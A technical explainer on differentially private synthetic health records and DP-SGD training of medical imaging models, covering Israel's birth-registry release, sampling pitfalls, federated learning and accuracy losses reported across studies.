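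The most successful methods for making synthetic records begin with the same kind of noisy count. They use cross-tabulations, also called marginals, which count the patients with each combination of values in a few columns, such as age group and diabetes status. The data holder chooses some cross-tabulations, adds noise to the counts, fits a statistical model to the results and draws artificial patients from the model.

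A hypothetical hospital has 10,000 patients and records, in three columns, whether each is 60 or over, has diabetes and has kidney disease. It splits a total ε of 1 equally between two tables, age by diabetes and diabetes by kidney disease. At ε = 0.5 per table, each cell receives Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 2.8, so the tables will disagree slightly. The first may give a count of 1,504 people with diabetes and the second 1,497, when the true number is 1,500. The fitting step finds one set of probabilities that comes as close as possible to both tables.

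To create a synthetic patient, the software draws an age group and diabetes status from the first table. It then randomly assigns whether the patient has kidney disease, using the rate in the second table for people with that diabetes status. It repeats this 10,000 times. The chosen tables, the model and the synthetic patients all satisfy differential privacy because the software doesn't use the real records again after the measurements.

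The next table compares the result with the real patients, leaving out the small errors from noise and sampling.

| Group | Real patients | Real share with kidney disease | Share in the synthetic records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or over, diabetes | 1,000 | 30% | 23% |
| Under 60, diabetes | 500 | 10% | 23% |
| 60 or over, no diabetes | 3,000 | 10% | 4% |
| Under 60, no diabetes | 5,500 | 1% | 4% |

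Both measured relationships are almost exactly right. But the hospital never measured how kidney disease varies with age, so the model gives people with the same diabetes status the same chance of kidney disease at any age. As a result, younger people with diabetes appear to have kidney disease more than twice as often as they really do. A larger ε would not fix this error, because noise did not cause it.

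The choice of tables therefore matters a great deal, and it gets harder as columns are added. A dataset with 108 columns has 5,778 possible pairs. Measuring all of them would spread the budget very thinly, but the data holder can't simply look through the real data for the strongest relationships either, because the choice itself could reveal something about a patient. The usual solution is the exponential mechanism, which gives every candidate table *q* a score and picks one at random with

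Pr[choose q] ∝ e^(ε × score(q) / 2Δ)

Here Δ is the most that one patient can change any score. Tables with high scores are much more likely to be chosen, but no single patient can change the odds by much.

The best-known methods differ mainly in how they score and combine the tables:

- MST measures every column separately and then selects just enough pairs to connect all the columns without forming a loop. For 108 columns that is 107 pairs.
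- AIM works in rounds. It starts with a rough model, looks for a table that the model gets badly wrong, measures that table with noise and refits. Users can tell it which relationships matter to them, and it gives these priority.
- PrivBayes arranges the columns in an order and links each one to a few earlier columns that help predict it. It then fills in the columns one at a time, as in the hospital example.
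- GEM also fits noisy tables, usually of three columns each, but with a neural network as the model.

According to *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025), researchers consider AIM and GEM state of the art, along with the much older PrivBayes.

### Neural networks that generate patients

Another approach uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) instead of tables. One neural network generates artificial records, and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. The first is trained to produce records that the second classifies as real. Only the second network uses real records, so a developer can protect patients by training it with DP-SGD, which adds noise to each training step. A variant called PATE instead divides the real records among several "teacher" networks, which vote on whether a record looks real, and adds noise to the votes.

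A GAN needs many noisy steps to learn even simple relationships between columns, whereas a cross-tabulation captures one in a single measurement. But a GAN can, in principle, also learn relationships among many columns that nobody thought to measure.

*Aim high, stay private* (Ghasemizade, Lovato and colleagues, 2026) compared AIM, MST and PATECTGAN, a PATE-based GAN, on health data from about 600 University of Vermont students. On a survey dataset with 108 columns and ε = 5, the average error in two-column tables was 0.38 for AIM, 0.39 for MST and 0.58 for the GAN. At ε = 1, the GAN's error was twice that of the other two. On a smaller dataset of 19 columns from wearable devices, the GAN did better by one of two error measures. AIM's error there hardly changed between ε = 1 and ε = 100, so most of it must have come from something other than the privacy noise.

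### Israel's birth registry

In February 2024 Israel's Ministry of Health published synthetic records based on the national registry of live births. *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (Hod and Canetti, 2024) describes how the researchers designed the release with officials and outside users. The release covers 165,915 births from 2014 and includes the month of birth, the mother's age, the number of children she has had, the length of the pregnancy, and the baby's sex and weight. The total ε is 9.98. The guarantee applies to each singleton birth, so a woman who had babies in two years would need protection in both years' releases.

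Officials did not want to publish tables, which are useful only for questions chosen in advance. At first they also resisted synthetic data, because its rows do not describe real births. Hod and Canetti addressed this concern by requiring what they call faithfulness, which means that the synthetic rows can be paired with real births that closely resemble them, using each birth only once. This is stricter than matching averages, because a dataset can have the right average birth weight and still contain babies unlike any in the registry.

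A model can meet the requirement that private records resemble real ones without depending on any one birth, because with only six fields most births look much like many others. The requirement is also easy to check privately. Adding one birth to the registry changes the largest possible number of pairs by at most one, so the count needs very little noise compared with 165,915.

The ministry also banned unique rows. Differential privacy does not require this, because a unique synthetic row need not correspond to a real person. But a mother who found the only row matching her own baby would probably not be reassured by a mathematical proof. The ban makes the data less useful to researchers, since the rarest combinations, such as a very premature baby born to an unusually old mother, are the most likely to disappear.

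The ministry would publish a dataset only if it passed a list of acceptance tests, which included these demands and checks that statistics from the synthetic records were close enough to those from the registry. But testing a release against the true data and trying again after a failure can destroy the privacy guarantee, as it did when the health official kept redrawing noise until the count looked right. Hod and Canetti also wanted to try various methods, settings and ways of grouping the values. Under the simple composition rule, a hundred attempts would use a hundred times the privacy budget of one.

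They solved this with private selection, a technique by Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar. Each attempt includes everything from grouping the values to testing the result, and the test scores themselves contain noise, so that a whole attempt satisfies differential privacy at some ε. In the simplest version, the computer repeats such attempts until one passes and publishes only that dataset. The probability of publishing a particular dataset *x* is then

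Pr[publish x] = Pr[an attempt produces x and passes] / Pr[an attempt passes]

One person's data can change the numerator of this fraction by a factor of at most e^ε and the denominator by at most e^ε in the other direction, so the whole fraction changes by a factor of at most e^(2ε). The search uses twice the privacy budget of a single attempt, however many attempts it takes, provided that the failed datasets and the number of failures stay secret. Hod and Canetti's search selected PrivBayes.

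A proof of this kind holds only if the numbers used in it are correct. After the release, Hod and Canetti found that they had miscalculated a sensitivity. If one person can change a quantity by twice as much as the programmer assumed, the noise is half as large as it should be and the true ε for that step is double the stated one. Nobody could detect such an error from the published records. Existing software also needed checking. Ted notes that the project reused parts of two open-source libraries and had to patch vulnerabilities in them.

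The ministry's release was a pilot. Hod and Canetti discuss extending it to later years, but there is no sign that this has happened. Foresight Institute's profile of Hod, *Shlomi Hod*, mentions only the February 2024 release, and Ted lists only births from 2014.

### False discoveries and missing relationships

Six columns are few for a medical dataset, and wider datasets are harder for theoretical reasons. Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan proved that, if standard cryptography is secure, no efficient method can turn every dataset into differentially private synthetic records that preserve all relationships between pairs of columns. An efficient method is one whose computing time stays manageable as the number of columns grows. With enough patients, a data holder can easily publish all the two-column tables with noise, but finding a set of synthetic records that fits all of them at once may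 take an impossibly long time.

The theorem concerns the worst case. Real medical data are usually less difficult than the datasets in the proof, and methods such as AIM often work well on them. But a data holder still has to check whether synthetic records preserve a relationship, even one that involves only two columns.

Errors in synthetic data are also harder for an analyst to allow for than noise in a table. The rows look like ordinary patients, and the analyst's software treats them as a random sample of real people, without accounting for the noise in the model that generated them. If the data holder generates a million rows from 500 patients, the software will report very small margins of error, although the extra rows contain no new information.

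In *Does Differentially Private Synthetic Data Lead to Synthetic Discoveries?*, Montoya Perez and colleagues (2024) used five methods, including a GAN and one based on noisy cross-tabulations, to generate synthetic versions of simulated data and two medical datasets. One medical dataset covered 500 prostate cancer patients, and the other covered 70,000 people from a study of heart disease. They then ran four common tests for differences between groups on the synthetic data. Many combinations of method and test produced far more false discoveries than the tests should allow, especially when ε was 1 or less, because the noise had created spurious differences between groups that came out as statistically significant.

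One method kept false discoveries at the proper rate for every ε tested. It smooths a noisy histogram, which makes groups look more alike. But this hides real differences, and the method found them reasonably often only with a large dataset and an ε of at least 5. An analyst with 500 patients and a strict privacy budget therefore has to expect either false findings or missed ones.

In the Vermont study, two analyses of the same kind of data turned out differently. Students had worn Oura rings, which record sleep and heart rate, and answered weekly surveys about stress and anxiety. Ghasemizade and colleagues first checked whether the ring data still showed that students were more stressed in weeks when they slept less than usual, then used a random forest to predict stress from the survey data. The table gives the results for AIM, averaged over ten synthetic datasets at each ε. R² is the share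 of the variation in stress that the model explains, and the coefficient measures how strongly stress falls as sleep rises.

| Data | R² for predicting stress | Coefficient for sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | −0.89 |
| ε = 1 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| ε = 5 | 0.64 | −0.33 |
| ε = 10 | 0.68 | −0.56 |
| ε = 100 | 0.72 | −0.60 |

Ghasemizade and colleagues recommend ε = 5 for this dataset, which works fairly well for predicting stress. But a researcher studying sleep would find an effect little more than a third of its real size, and the results would vary widely from one synthetic dataset to the next. Even at ε = 100, where there is hardly any noise, a third of the effect is missing. This is probably because the analysis compares each student with that student's own average over several weeks, whereas AIM models each weekly row separately.

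The same choice weakens the privacy guarantee, because the ε of 5 protects one weekly row and a student with ten rows has a total ε of 50. Ghasemizade and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no formal protection for a participant's whole contribution. They also chose ε by comparing the synthetic data with the originals, which they note can leak information. Hod and Canetti's private selection avoids that leak, but it would have used part of the privacy budget.

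As further evidence of privacy, they tried to work out whether particular records had been in the data, and did no better than chance. This is weak support because they attacked only ten records from each dataset and trained the generator once on all the data, whereas a proper test would compare generators trained with and without the target record. They did show that the original data needed protection, by linking four rows of the de-identified ring data to survey rows using the week, the stress score and the approximate hours of sleep.

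All this makes synthetic records a poor basis for open-ended research. The European Health Data Space, a new EU system for sharing health data across borders, is meant to support work ranging from drug development to hospital planning, and several companies have proposed using synthetic records for it. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) argues that they are unsuitable for such a broad purpose when the results must be valid. However, it regards the US census's synthetic microdata as a possible blueprint.

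The census and the Israeli registry have few fields, and their makers could check the main uses before publication. For other questions, researchers can write and test their code on synthetic records, then ask the data holder to run it on the real ones. The holder can add noise to the final results, so the privacy budget goes to the questions researchers actually ask.

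## Training a medical model under differential privacy

A hospital that wants to publish a trained model can train it with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which limits each record's influence and adds noise at every step of training. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues presented the method in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). Adding noise only at the end works badly because nobody has a good way to calculate how far one patient's record can change a model's millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, over a whole training run. The paper points out that a developer would have to assume the worst and add so much noise that it would destroy the model.

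### One step of DP-SGD

Training uses a gradient for each image, which is a list with one number per parameter. Each number is the rate at which the model's error on that image would rise if that parameter increased. Moving the parameters in the opposite direction reduces the error. The length of a gradient, written ‖g‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

In Abadi and colleagues' version, one step goes as follows:

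1. **Sample a batch.** The software picks each of the N records independently with probability q = L/N, so a batch contains L records on average.
2. **Compute one gradient per record.** For record xᵢ and parameters θ, this is g(xᵢ) = ∇ℒ(θ, xᵢ), where ℒ is the error.
3. **Clip.** The software shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit C to length C, keeping its direction: ḡ(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ) / max(1, ‖g(xᵢ)‖ / C).
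4. **Add noise and average.** The software adds up the clipped gradients, adds noise to the sum and divides by L: g̃ = (1/L) × (Σ ḡ(xᵢ) + N(0, σ²C²I)). The second term in the brackets is Gaussian noise, drawn separately for every parameter with a standard deviation of σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. **Update.** The new parameters are θ − η × g̃, where η sets the size of the step.
6. **Charge the accountant.** A program called the privacy accountant adds the step to the running total of ε and δ. Training stops before the total exceeds the budget.

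As a small example, suppose a model has two parameters, C = 1 and the batch contains two patients. The first patient's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so clipping scales it down to (0.6, 0.8). The second patient's gradient is (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5 and stays as it is. The sum is (0.9, 0.4). If the noise is (−0.7, 1.1), the total becomes (0.2, 1.5), and dividing by two gives (0.1, 0.75). The noise greatly changes the direction of the step, as expected with only two patients.

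Clipping makes the privacy proof possible. Adding or removing any patient's image, however unusual, changes the sum of clipped gradients by a vector of length at most C, so the step is a Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity C. The software must add the noise before dividing the sum by the planned batch size L, because the same amount of noise added to the average would be L times larger than necessary. It divides by the planned size because the actual size depends on whose records are in the data.

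In Abadi and colleagues' analysis, the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows how the training works, has the finished parameters and controls every record except the one being protected.

### Adding up thousands of steps

Random sampling greatly reduces the privacy loss from each step. If the sampling rate q is 1%, a given patient is absent from 99 batches in 100, and an attacker doesn't know which ones. For small ε, a step with a privacy loss of ε for the records in the batch has a loss of only about qε for the dataset as a whole.

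Abadi and colleagues' accountant tracks essentially the same quantity as the Rényi accounting that most developers now use. They proved that a guarantee of ε and δ over T steps needs a noise multiplier of about

σ ≥ c × q × √(T × ln(1/δ)) / ε

where c is a constant. With q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, they calculated that 10,000 steps use an ε of 1.26, whereas the best earlier method would have given 9.34. Four times as many steps use 2.55, about twice as much. If every record took part in all 10,000 steps, the same noise would give an ε of more than 400.

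### Why a model can learn from such noisy steps

Measured by length, the noise added in training can be much larger than the signal. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to recognise findings on chest X-rays, using two sizes of the ConvNeXt image network. The smaller one has 27.8 million parameters. With a clipping limit of C = 1 and a noise multiplier of 1, each parameter receives noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the noise as a whole has a length of about √27,800,000, or 5,270. Dividing by the batch size of 256 reduces this to about 21. The signal, which is the average of the clipped gradients, has a length of at most about 1.

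The length of the noise depends on how many parameters the developer trains. The table lists this length for the smaller network and for three ways of training the larger one.

| What the developer trains | Parameters | Noise length, batch of 256 | Noise length, batch of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the larger network | 49.5 million | 27 | 1.7 |
| All of the smaller network | 27.8 million | 21 | 1.3 |
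| Small added layers and the final layer | 2.2 million | 5.8 | 0.36 |
| Only the final layer | 3,845 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

A model can still learn when the noise is 21 times as long as the signal, because the noise is spread randomly across 27.8 million dimensions. Along the signal's direction, the noise's standard deviation is only 1/256 (0.004) of the signal's length. The rest of the noise moves the model in other directions, which does little harm if the error hardly changes along them. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues cite a result that the damage need not grow with the number of parameters when the gradients lie mostly in a few directions.

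The noise also partly cancels over time. If the signal kept the same direction and a length of 1, it would add up to T after T steps, while the accumulated noise would grow only to about 21 × √T. The signal would exceed the noise after about 424 steps. In practice, the signal is weaker because different patients' gradients partly cancel each other. At a length of 0.1, it would take about 42,000 steps to exceed the noise, and each step uses up some of the privacy budget.

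Larger batches help less than they appear to in the table, because its two columns don't offer equal privacy. Each patient is 16 times as likely to be in a batch of 4,096 as in a batch of 256. To keep ε and the number of passes through the data the same, by the formula, the noise multiplier must be four times as large, so the noise falls from 21 to about 5 instead of 1.3. Training also takes only a sixteenth as many steps. Abadi and colleagues got their best results with batches of roughly √N records, or about 245 for their 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Later researchers recovered much of the lost accuracy on ordinary photographs with very large batches and long training, but as Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues note, a hospital training on its own patients' data rarely has the resources for this.

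A larger dataset is a clearer advantage. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used batches of 128 throughout, so each image had a 1.1% chance of entering a given step in their smallest training set (12,000 images), but only a 0.09% chance in their largest (137,902). By the formula, with the same noise and number of steps, ε would be about a twelfth as large for patients in the largest set.

Developers can also start from a model already trained on other images. It needs smaller changes to fit the new task, so the noise disrupts less, and Mohammadi and colleagues describe this as a consistently effective way to limit accuracy loss. But if the starting model was trained on other patients' X-rays, the new guarantee doesn't cover those patients. They have a guarantee only if the starting model's developer also used DP-SGD.

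### Computing costs and changes to the network

Ordinary training needs only the average gradient of a batch, which graphics processors (GPUs) compute efficiently. DP-SGD needs each patient's gradient separately to clip it. For a network with 27.8 million parameters, one gradient takes up about 111 megabytes at standard precision, so storing 256 of them takes 28 gigabytes.

*Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning* (Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues, 2024) measured how much Opacus, the most widely used software for DP-SGD, slows training. Training was 2.6 to 3.2 times slower for vision transformers, a recent type of image network, and 4 to 8 times slower for ResNets, an older type. On a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, a medium-sized transformer could process 268 images at once in ordinary training but only 35 with Opacus.

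The batch size in the privacy calculation can be larger than what fits in memory. The software can work through a batch of 25,000 examples in small groups, add up the clipped gradients and add noise once at the end. This takes longer than processing the whole batch at once but gives the same result.

Better software avoids much of the extra work. Ghost clipping calculates the length of each patient's gradient without storing the gradient, then weights each patient's error to have the same effect as clipping. It raised the limit from 35 images to 257, and methods of this kind roughly halved the slowdown. A program that Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues wrote with a different toolkit was only about 1.2 times slower than ordinary training.

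These computing demands are manageable for a hospital. In Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' study, a pass through the data took about twice as long with DP-SGD as without it. Their 125 main training runs, 100 of them private, took 1,616 GPU hours, or about 13 each.

DP-SGD also rules out some common parts of a network, such as batch normalisation, which rescales each image's values using the average and spread of the whole batch. One patient's image then affects the gradients of all the others, so clipping that patient's own gradient no longer limits the patient's influence. Ziller and colleagues built software that removes these layers automatically. Mohammadi and colleagues found that researchers most often replace them with group normalisation, which uses only values from the same image.

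Most developers also give up data augmentation, which means training on slightly altered copies of each image. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that augmentation can make gradients more variable, which adds to the instability from the noise. They found only two studies that reported using it with DP-SGD, and called for controlled experiments. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues flipped and rotated images in ordinary training but not in private training, so some of the accuracy they lost may come from the missing augmentation rather than the noise.

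Standard software for differentially private training protects each image rather than each patient. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues give guarantees per X-ray, as does *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026). Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' largest dataset has 193,361 X-rays from 54,176 patients, an average of 3.6 each. Under group privacy, ε is multiplied by the number of images a person has in the training data, so someone with four images has an ε of 4 when the stated value is 1. To protect the whole patient, the software would have to sample patients instead of images and clip the combined gradient from all of a patient's images.

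### Privacy spent on choosing settings

A developer has to choose the clipping limit, batch size, learning rate and number of steps, usually by training several models and keeping the best. This choice can reveal something about the patients, since one person's record might change which model is kept. Abadi and colleagues note that a developer can add up the privacy loss from all the attempts. Ten attempts at ε = 1 each then total ε = 10, or roughly 3 with joint accounting. Private selection, which Israel's health ministry used for its birth records, can give a lower total when there are many attempts. Developers can also choose the settings using public images, which adds no privacy loss.

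Choosing the best pass through the data within a single run raises the same problem. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues saved the model from the pass with the highest accuracy on a separate set of validation images. At the strictest privacy budget, models pretrained on chest X-rays had used about two-thirds of their ε by that pass, on average. As the researchers acknowledge, the ε for the whole run still applies, because they chose the pass after training had ended. The guarantee also covers only the training images. The validation images influenced the choice without any added noise, so the patients in them have no formal protection, although the images' influence is small.

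### Random sampling in proofs and shuffling in code

The accountant's privacy proof requires every record to have an independent chance of entering each batch, a method called Poisson sampling. Most training software instead shuffles the records, divides them into equal batches and works through them in order. This is faster because GPUs work best with fixed-size batches, and a large dataset may not fit in memory for random access. But each record then appears exactly once per pass, so the batches depend on one another and the proof no longer applies. Abadi and colleagues wrote that they shuffled in practice and assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis".

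Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Scalable DP-SGD* that shuffling can give substantially weaker privacy than Poisson sampling with the same noise. They question the common practice of shuffling the data but reporting the ε for Poisson sampling.

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues measured the gap in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024). They trained models many times with and without a target record, and a simulated attacker guessed each time whether the training data included it. The attacker's error rates give a lower limit on the true ε. For example, if the attacker detects the record in 10% of the runs that include it and raises false alarms in 1% of the runs that don't, ε is at least about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

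Annamalai and colleagues tested models trained on small pictures of clothing with a stated ε of 1. With batches of 100, the true ε was at least 3.46. With batches of 1,000, the measured value was 0.96, so the test found no violation. The largest gaps between stated and measured ε in their experiments were about fourfold, except with two faulty kinds of shuffling, which produced larger gaps. In one of these, the software forms the batches first and then shuffles only their order, and the true ε was at least 1 when the stated value was 0.1.

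These attackers were unusually powerful, and the gap often appeared only with small batches, so shuffling the data probably does not quadruple a patient's practical risk. But the reported ε is still wrong, because it is supposed to hold against the strongest attacker.

Developers can avoid the problem fairly easily by using Poisson sampling, which Opacus supports and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used. For datasets too large for memory, Chua and colleagues set a maximum batch size, fill smaller batches with blank records and drop records at random from the rare batches that are too large. They adjust the proof to allow for the dropped records, and the models lose almost no accuracy. Other researchers are extending the proofs to more practical sampling methods. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) gives a tight analysis of one in which each record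 goes into a randomly chosen batch. Even with correct sampling, there is still a trade-off between privacy and accuracy. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) proves limits on this trade-off under shuffling, and similar limits hold for Poisson sampling.

The noise also has to be unpredictable. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used an ordinary random-number generator with a fixed starting number, 42, to make their experiment repeatable. Anyone who knows that number can, in principle, regenerate the noise, and the privacy guarantee depends on nobody being able to do so. This matters little for a research study that does not publish its models. A hospital that releases a model needs a secure generator, such as the one in Ziller and colleagues' software, and must keep the starting number secret.

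### Using and retraining the finished model

Predictions from a finished model are post-processing, so they do not increase ε for the patients in the training data. Mohammadi and colleagues contrast this with systems that consult the original records for each answer or add fresh noise to every prediction. Those systems use up some of the privacy budget with each query.

Retraining also uses privacy budget. Suppose a hospital trains a new model every year on all its patients, with ε = 3 each time. After five years, a patient included from the start has a total ε of 15 under simple composition. The hospital could instead update the existing model using only the new patients' records. The earlier patients would then stay at 3, because the update uses none of their records, only a model the hospital has already released. But the model may gradually lose what it learned from them.

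### Training across several hospitals

A single hospital often has too few patients for DP-SGD to work well, but federated learning lets several hospitals train one model together. In each of many rounds, a central server sends out the current model, each hospital trains it on its own patients' data and returns the change in the parameters, and the server averages these updates. The updates need noise because attackers can sometimes reconstruct training images from them.

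The hospitals can let the server add the noise, but then they have to trust it with their exact updates. Or each hospital can add noise to its update before sending it, which protects its patients from the server too but makes the model less accurate. If each hospital adds as much noise as the server would have, the noise in the sum of their updates is √5 (about 2.2) times as large with five hospitals and ten times as large with a hundred.

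Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy*, tested adding noise at the hospitals, using five public heart-disease datasets and treating each as a separate hospital. The datasets have 5,158 records, of which 4,238 come from one study in Framingham, Massachusetts, and only 123 from Switzerland. A small network used 13 facts about each patient, such as age and blood pressure, to predict who was at high risk. Each simulated hospital clipped its whole update to length 1 and added noise with σ = 0.8. The server combined the updates over 100 rounds, using a running average to smooth the noise.

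Tertulino and colleagues report an F1 score of 79.2% with noise, at a stated ε of about 4.2, and 79.5% without noise. The F1 score is high only if a model finds most high-risk patients and raises few false alarms. The researchers conclude that privacy barely reduces performance here.

That ε cannot be right for what the server receives. With σ = 0.8, ε is about 5.7 for a single round at δ = 10⁻⁵, and about 130 if every hospital takes part in all 100 rounds. Even at a very loose δ of 0.01, the total would be above 100. Random sampling could lower it, as it does in DP-SGD, but not by much with only five hospitals.

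It is also surprising that accuracy fell by only 0.3 points after 100 rounds. The network has about 3,000 parameters, so by the earlier arithmetic the noise in each hospital's update has a length of about 44, while the update itself has a length of at most 1. A running average removes some of this noise, but the result needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

Tertulino and colleagues say their guarantee protects a hospital's participation, and they rely mainly on keeping records at the hospital to protect individual patients. A sound guarantee for a whole hospital would also cover its patients, at up to 2ε, because changing one patient's record can at most replace the hospital's clipped update with another. But an ε of 130 is too large to protect either the hospital or its patients. Each hospital could protect patients directly by running DP-SGD on its own records, though Tertulino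 and colleagues expect this would reduce accuracy much more.

Mohammadi and colleagues found that federated studies often leave out key privacy parameters, which makes the studies hard to check. Of the nine federated studies in their table of DP-SGD applications, five do not name the method used to add up the privacy loss.

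## How much accuracy medical models lose

Some medical models keep nearly all their accuracy when trained with differential privacy, while others become useless. The loss depends on ε, the kind of data, the number of patients and what the model had learned before training on their records.

### Results from 74 studies

Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of private deep learning on medical data, published up to March 2025. They conclude that models usually stay close to their normal accuracy at an ε of about 10, especially with medical images, but often lose a lot of accuracy at an ε of about 1. Models trained on small or very mixed datasets lose the most. The table shows some of the results they collected.

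| Data | Measure | Without privacy | Strict budget | Looser budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT scans | AUROC | 99.7% | 92.0% (ε = 0.5) | 99.3% (ε = 8) |
| Chest X-rays | AUROC | 89.7% | 84.0% (ε = 0.5) | 87.4% (ε = 7.9) |
| Brain MRI scans | Accuracy | 90.1% | 81.6% (ε = 1) | 90% (ε = 10) |
| Speech of patients with speech disorders | Accuracy | 99.1% | 88.3% (ε = 0.9) | 95% (ε = 7.5) |
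| Skin images | Accuracy | 69.1% | 43% (ε = 3) | 61% (ε = 10) |
| Health records (synthetic) | AUROC | 80% | 66% (ε = 1) | 68% (ε = 10) |

At ε = 0.5, the chest X-ray model ranks the healthy patient above the sick one in 16.0% of pairs instead of 10.3%. That is over 50% more errors, even though the loss may look small. The loss is much larger for skin images, at 26 points with ε = 3. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute such differences to more varied images, smaller datasets and harder tasks.

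Calling an ε between 5 and 10 strong protection is generous. At ε = 8, including one person's record can make a result up to about 3,000 times as likely as it would be without that record. The reassuring results in the last column therefore come with a weak formal privacy guarantee.

The evidence for these general conclusions is also patchy. The review compares accuracy at different privacy budgets for only 27 of the 74 studies, and 11 of the 29 rows in that comparison have a result for only one of the two budget levels. Many studies don't report the clipping limit, the noise multiplier or the number of passes through the data, so other researchers cannot tell whether a poor result came from privacy or from poor settings.

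Some of the results are odd. In one study of tissue images, accuracy was 81% at ε = 2.9 but 78% at ε = 10, although a higher ε means weaker privacy and should allow better accuracy. Another model had an F1 score of about 20% both with and without privacy, so it had little accuracy to lose. Mohammadi and colleagues call the losses in MRI at ε = 10 modest, but in a study they cite, accuracy fell from 88% to 78% at ε = 5.6, according to their own table.

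The pattern has an exception when models are tested at hospitals that didn't supply the training data. In a study of chest X-rays, AUROC at these hospitals ranged from 68% to 90% without privacy and from 67% to 89% at an ε of about 1. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that the noise added for privacy may stop a model from fitting the peculiarities of one hospital.

### What the model learned beforehand

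Starting with a network already trained on other images reduces the loss of accuracy. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested how much the choice of starting network matters, using 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets in four countries. They trained the models to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, pneumonia and atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue). A fifth label, "no finding", marked healthy X-rays.

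They compared five starting points:

- random numbers, which means training from scratch
- ImageNet, a collection of labelled everyday photographs
- about 1.7 billion web images without labels
- 153,255 labelled chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a hospital in Boston
- the same Boston X-rays, but with DP-SGD in this first stage too

The researchers trained models from each starting point on each dataset, both without differential privacy and at four privacy budgets. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over the five labels and the five datasets.

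| Starting point | No privacy | ε ≤ 9 | ε ≤ 6 | ε ≤ 3 | ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 87.1 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 82.1 |
| Chest X-rays, with DP-SGD | 84.4 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 77.2 |
| Web images without labels | 85.7 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 74.2 | 73.2 |
| Labelled photographs | 84.6 | 72.6 | 72.0 | 70.1 | 66.8 |
| None (from scratch) | 63.9 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 52.1 |

Models pretrained on chest X-rays lost 5.1 points when trained with differential privacy at ε ≤ 1 rather than without it, while models pretrained on labelled photographs lost 17.8 points. Without privacy, the two groups differed by only 2.6 points.

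The gap was widest on the smallest dataset, which had 12,000 training images from Vietnam. At ε ≤ 1, AUROC fell from 88.5% to 59.4% for the model pretrained on photographs and from 94.3% to 90.5% for the one pretrained on chest X-rays.

Loosening the privacy budget by raising the limit on ε from 1 to 9 recovered less than one point of accuracy for models that started from chest X-rays, and only about six points for those that started from photographs. The models that started from photographs were still 12 points below their accuracy without privacy, a larger loss than the modest one the 74-study review would lead one to expect near ε = 10. Some of the remaining loss may come from clipping or the lack of data augmentation rather than the noise.

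The type of image the network had learned from mattered more than whether it had learned with labels. At ε ≤ 1, switching from labelled photographs to labelled chest X-rays gained 15.3 points, while switching from labelled photographs to the much larger set of unlabelled web images gained 6.4. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues had no suitable network trained on unlabelled chest X-rays, so they could not test whether the two gains would add up.

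Models trained from scratch stayed near chance at every privacy budget. Privacy is only part of the reason, because these models reached just 63.9% without it. In the non-private runs, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained them for 20 passes through the data, at a low learning rate that suits a network needing only small adjustments. Longer training at a higher learning rate would probably have worked better, at least without privacy.

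One of the five datasets, ChestX-ray14, comes from the US National Institutes of Health. In 2020, other researchers trained private models on it that did no better than chance. At ε ≤ 1, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' models reached 73.7% on it when first trained on chest X-rays and 59.2% when first trained on photographs. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the 2020 models had to predict 14 findings instead of five labels.

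Starting from chest X-rays also gave these models an advantage that other projects may not have. They had already been trained to recognise the same five labels, so they worked before being trained on any of the new hospital's images. In seven of the 100 private training runs, all of them starting from chest X-rays, further noisy training did not improve the model after the first pass. Much of the 82.1% may therefore come from the Boston patients' data. A hospital that wants to detect a disease missing from public collections could lose much more accuracy.

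Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also acknowledge that, in private training, they used half the usual learning rate for the models that started from chest X-rays. Part of those models' advantage could come from the lower rate.

### Training fewer parameters

Developers can also reduce the total noise by training only small added layers and the final layer, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested it on two datasets with three of the starting points, and it beat training the whole network in 11 of 12 comparisons. The average gain was 10 points for models that started from photographs and 2.6 for those that started from chest X-rays.

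For models pretrained on chest X-rays, LoRA roughly halved the accuracy lost to privacy at ε ≤ 1, from 3.8 points to 1.8 on the Vietnamese dataset and from 5.5 to 2.5 on CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford. Models pretrained on photographs still scored lower than those pretrained on chest X-rays, even with the best of three training methods, so LoRA did not make up for a poor starting point.

### Accuracy at a new hospital

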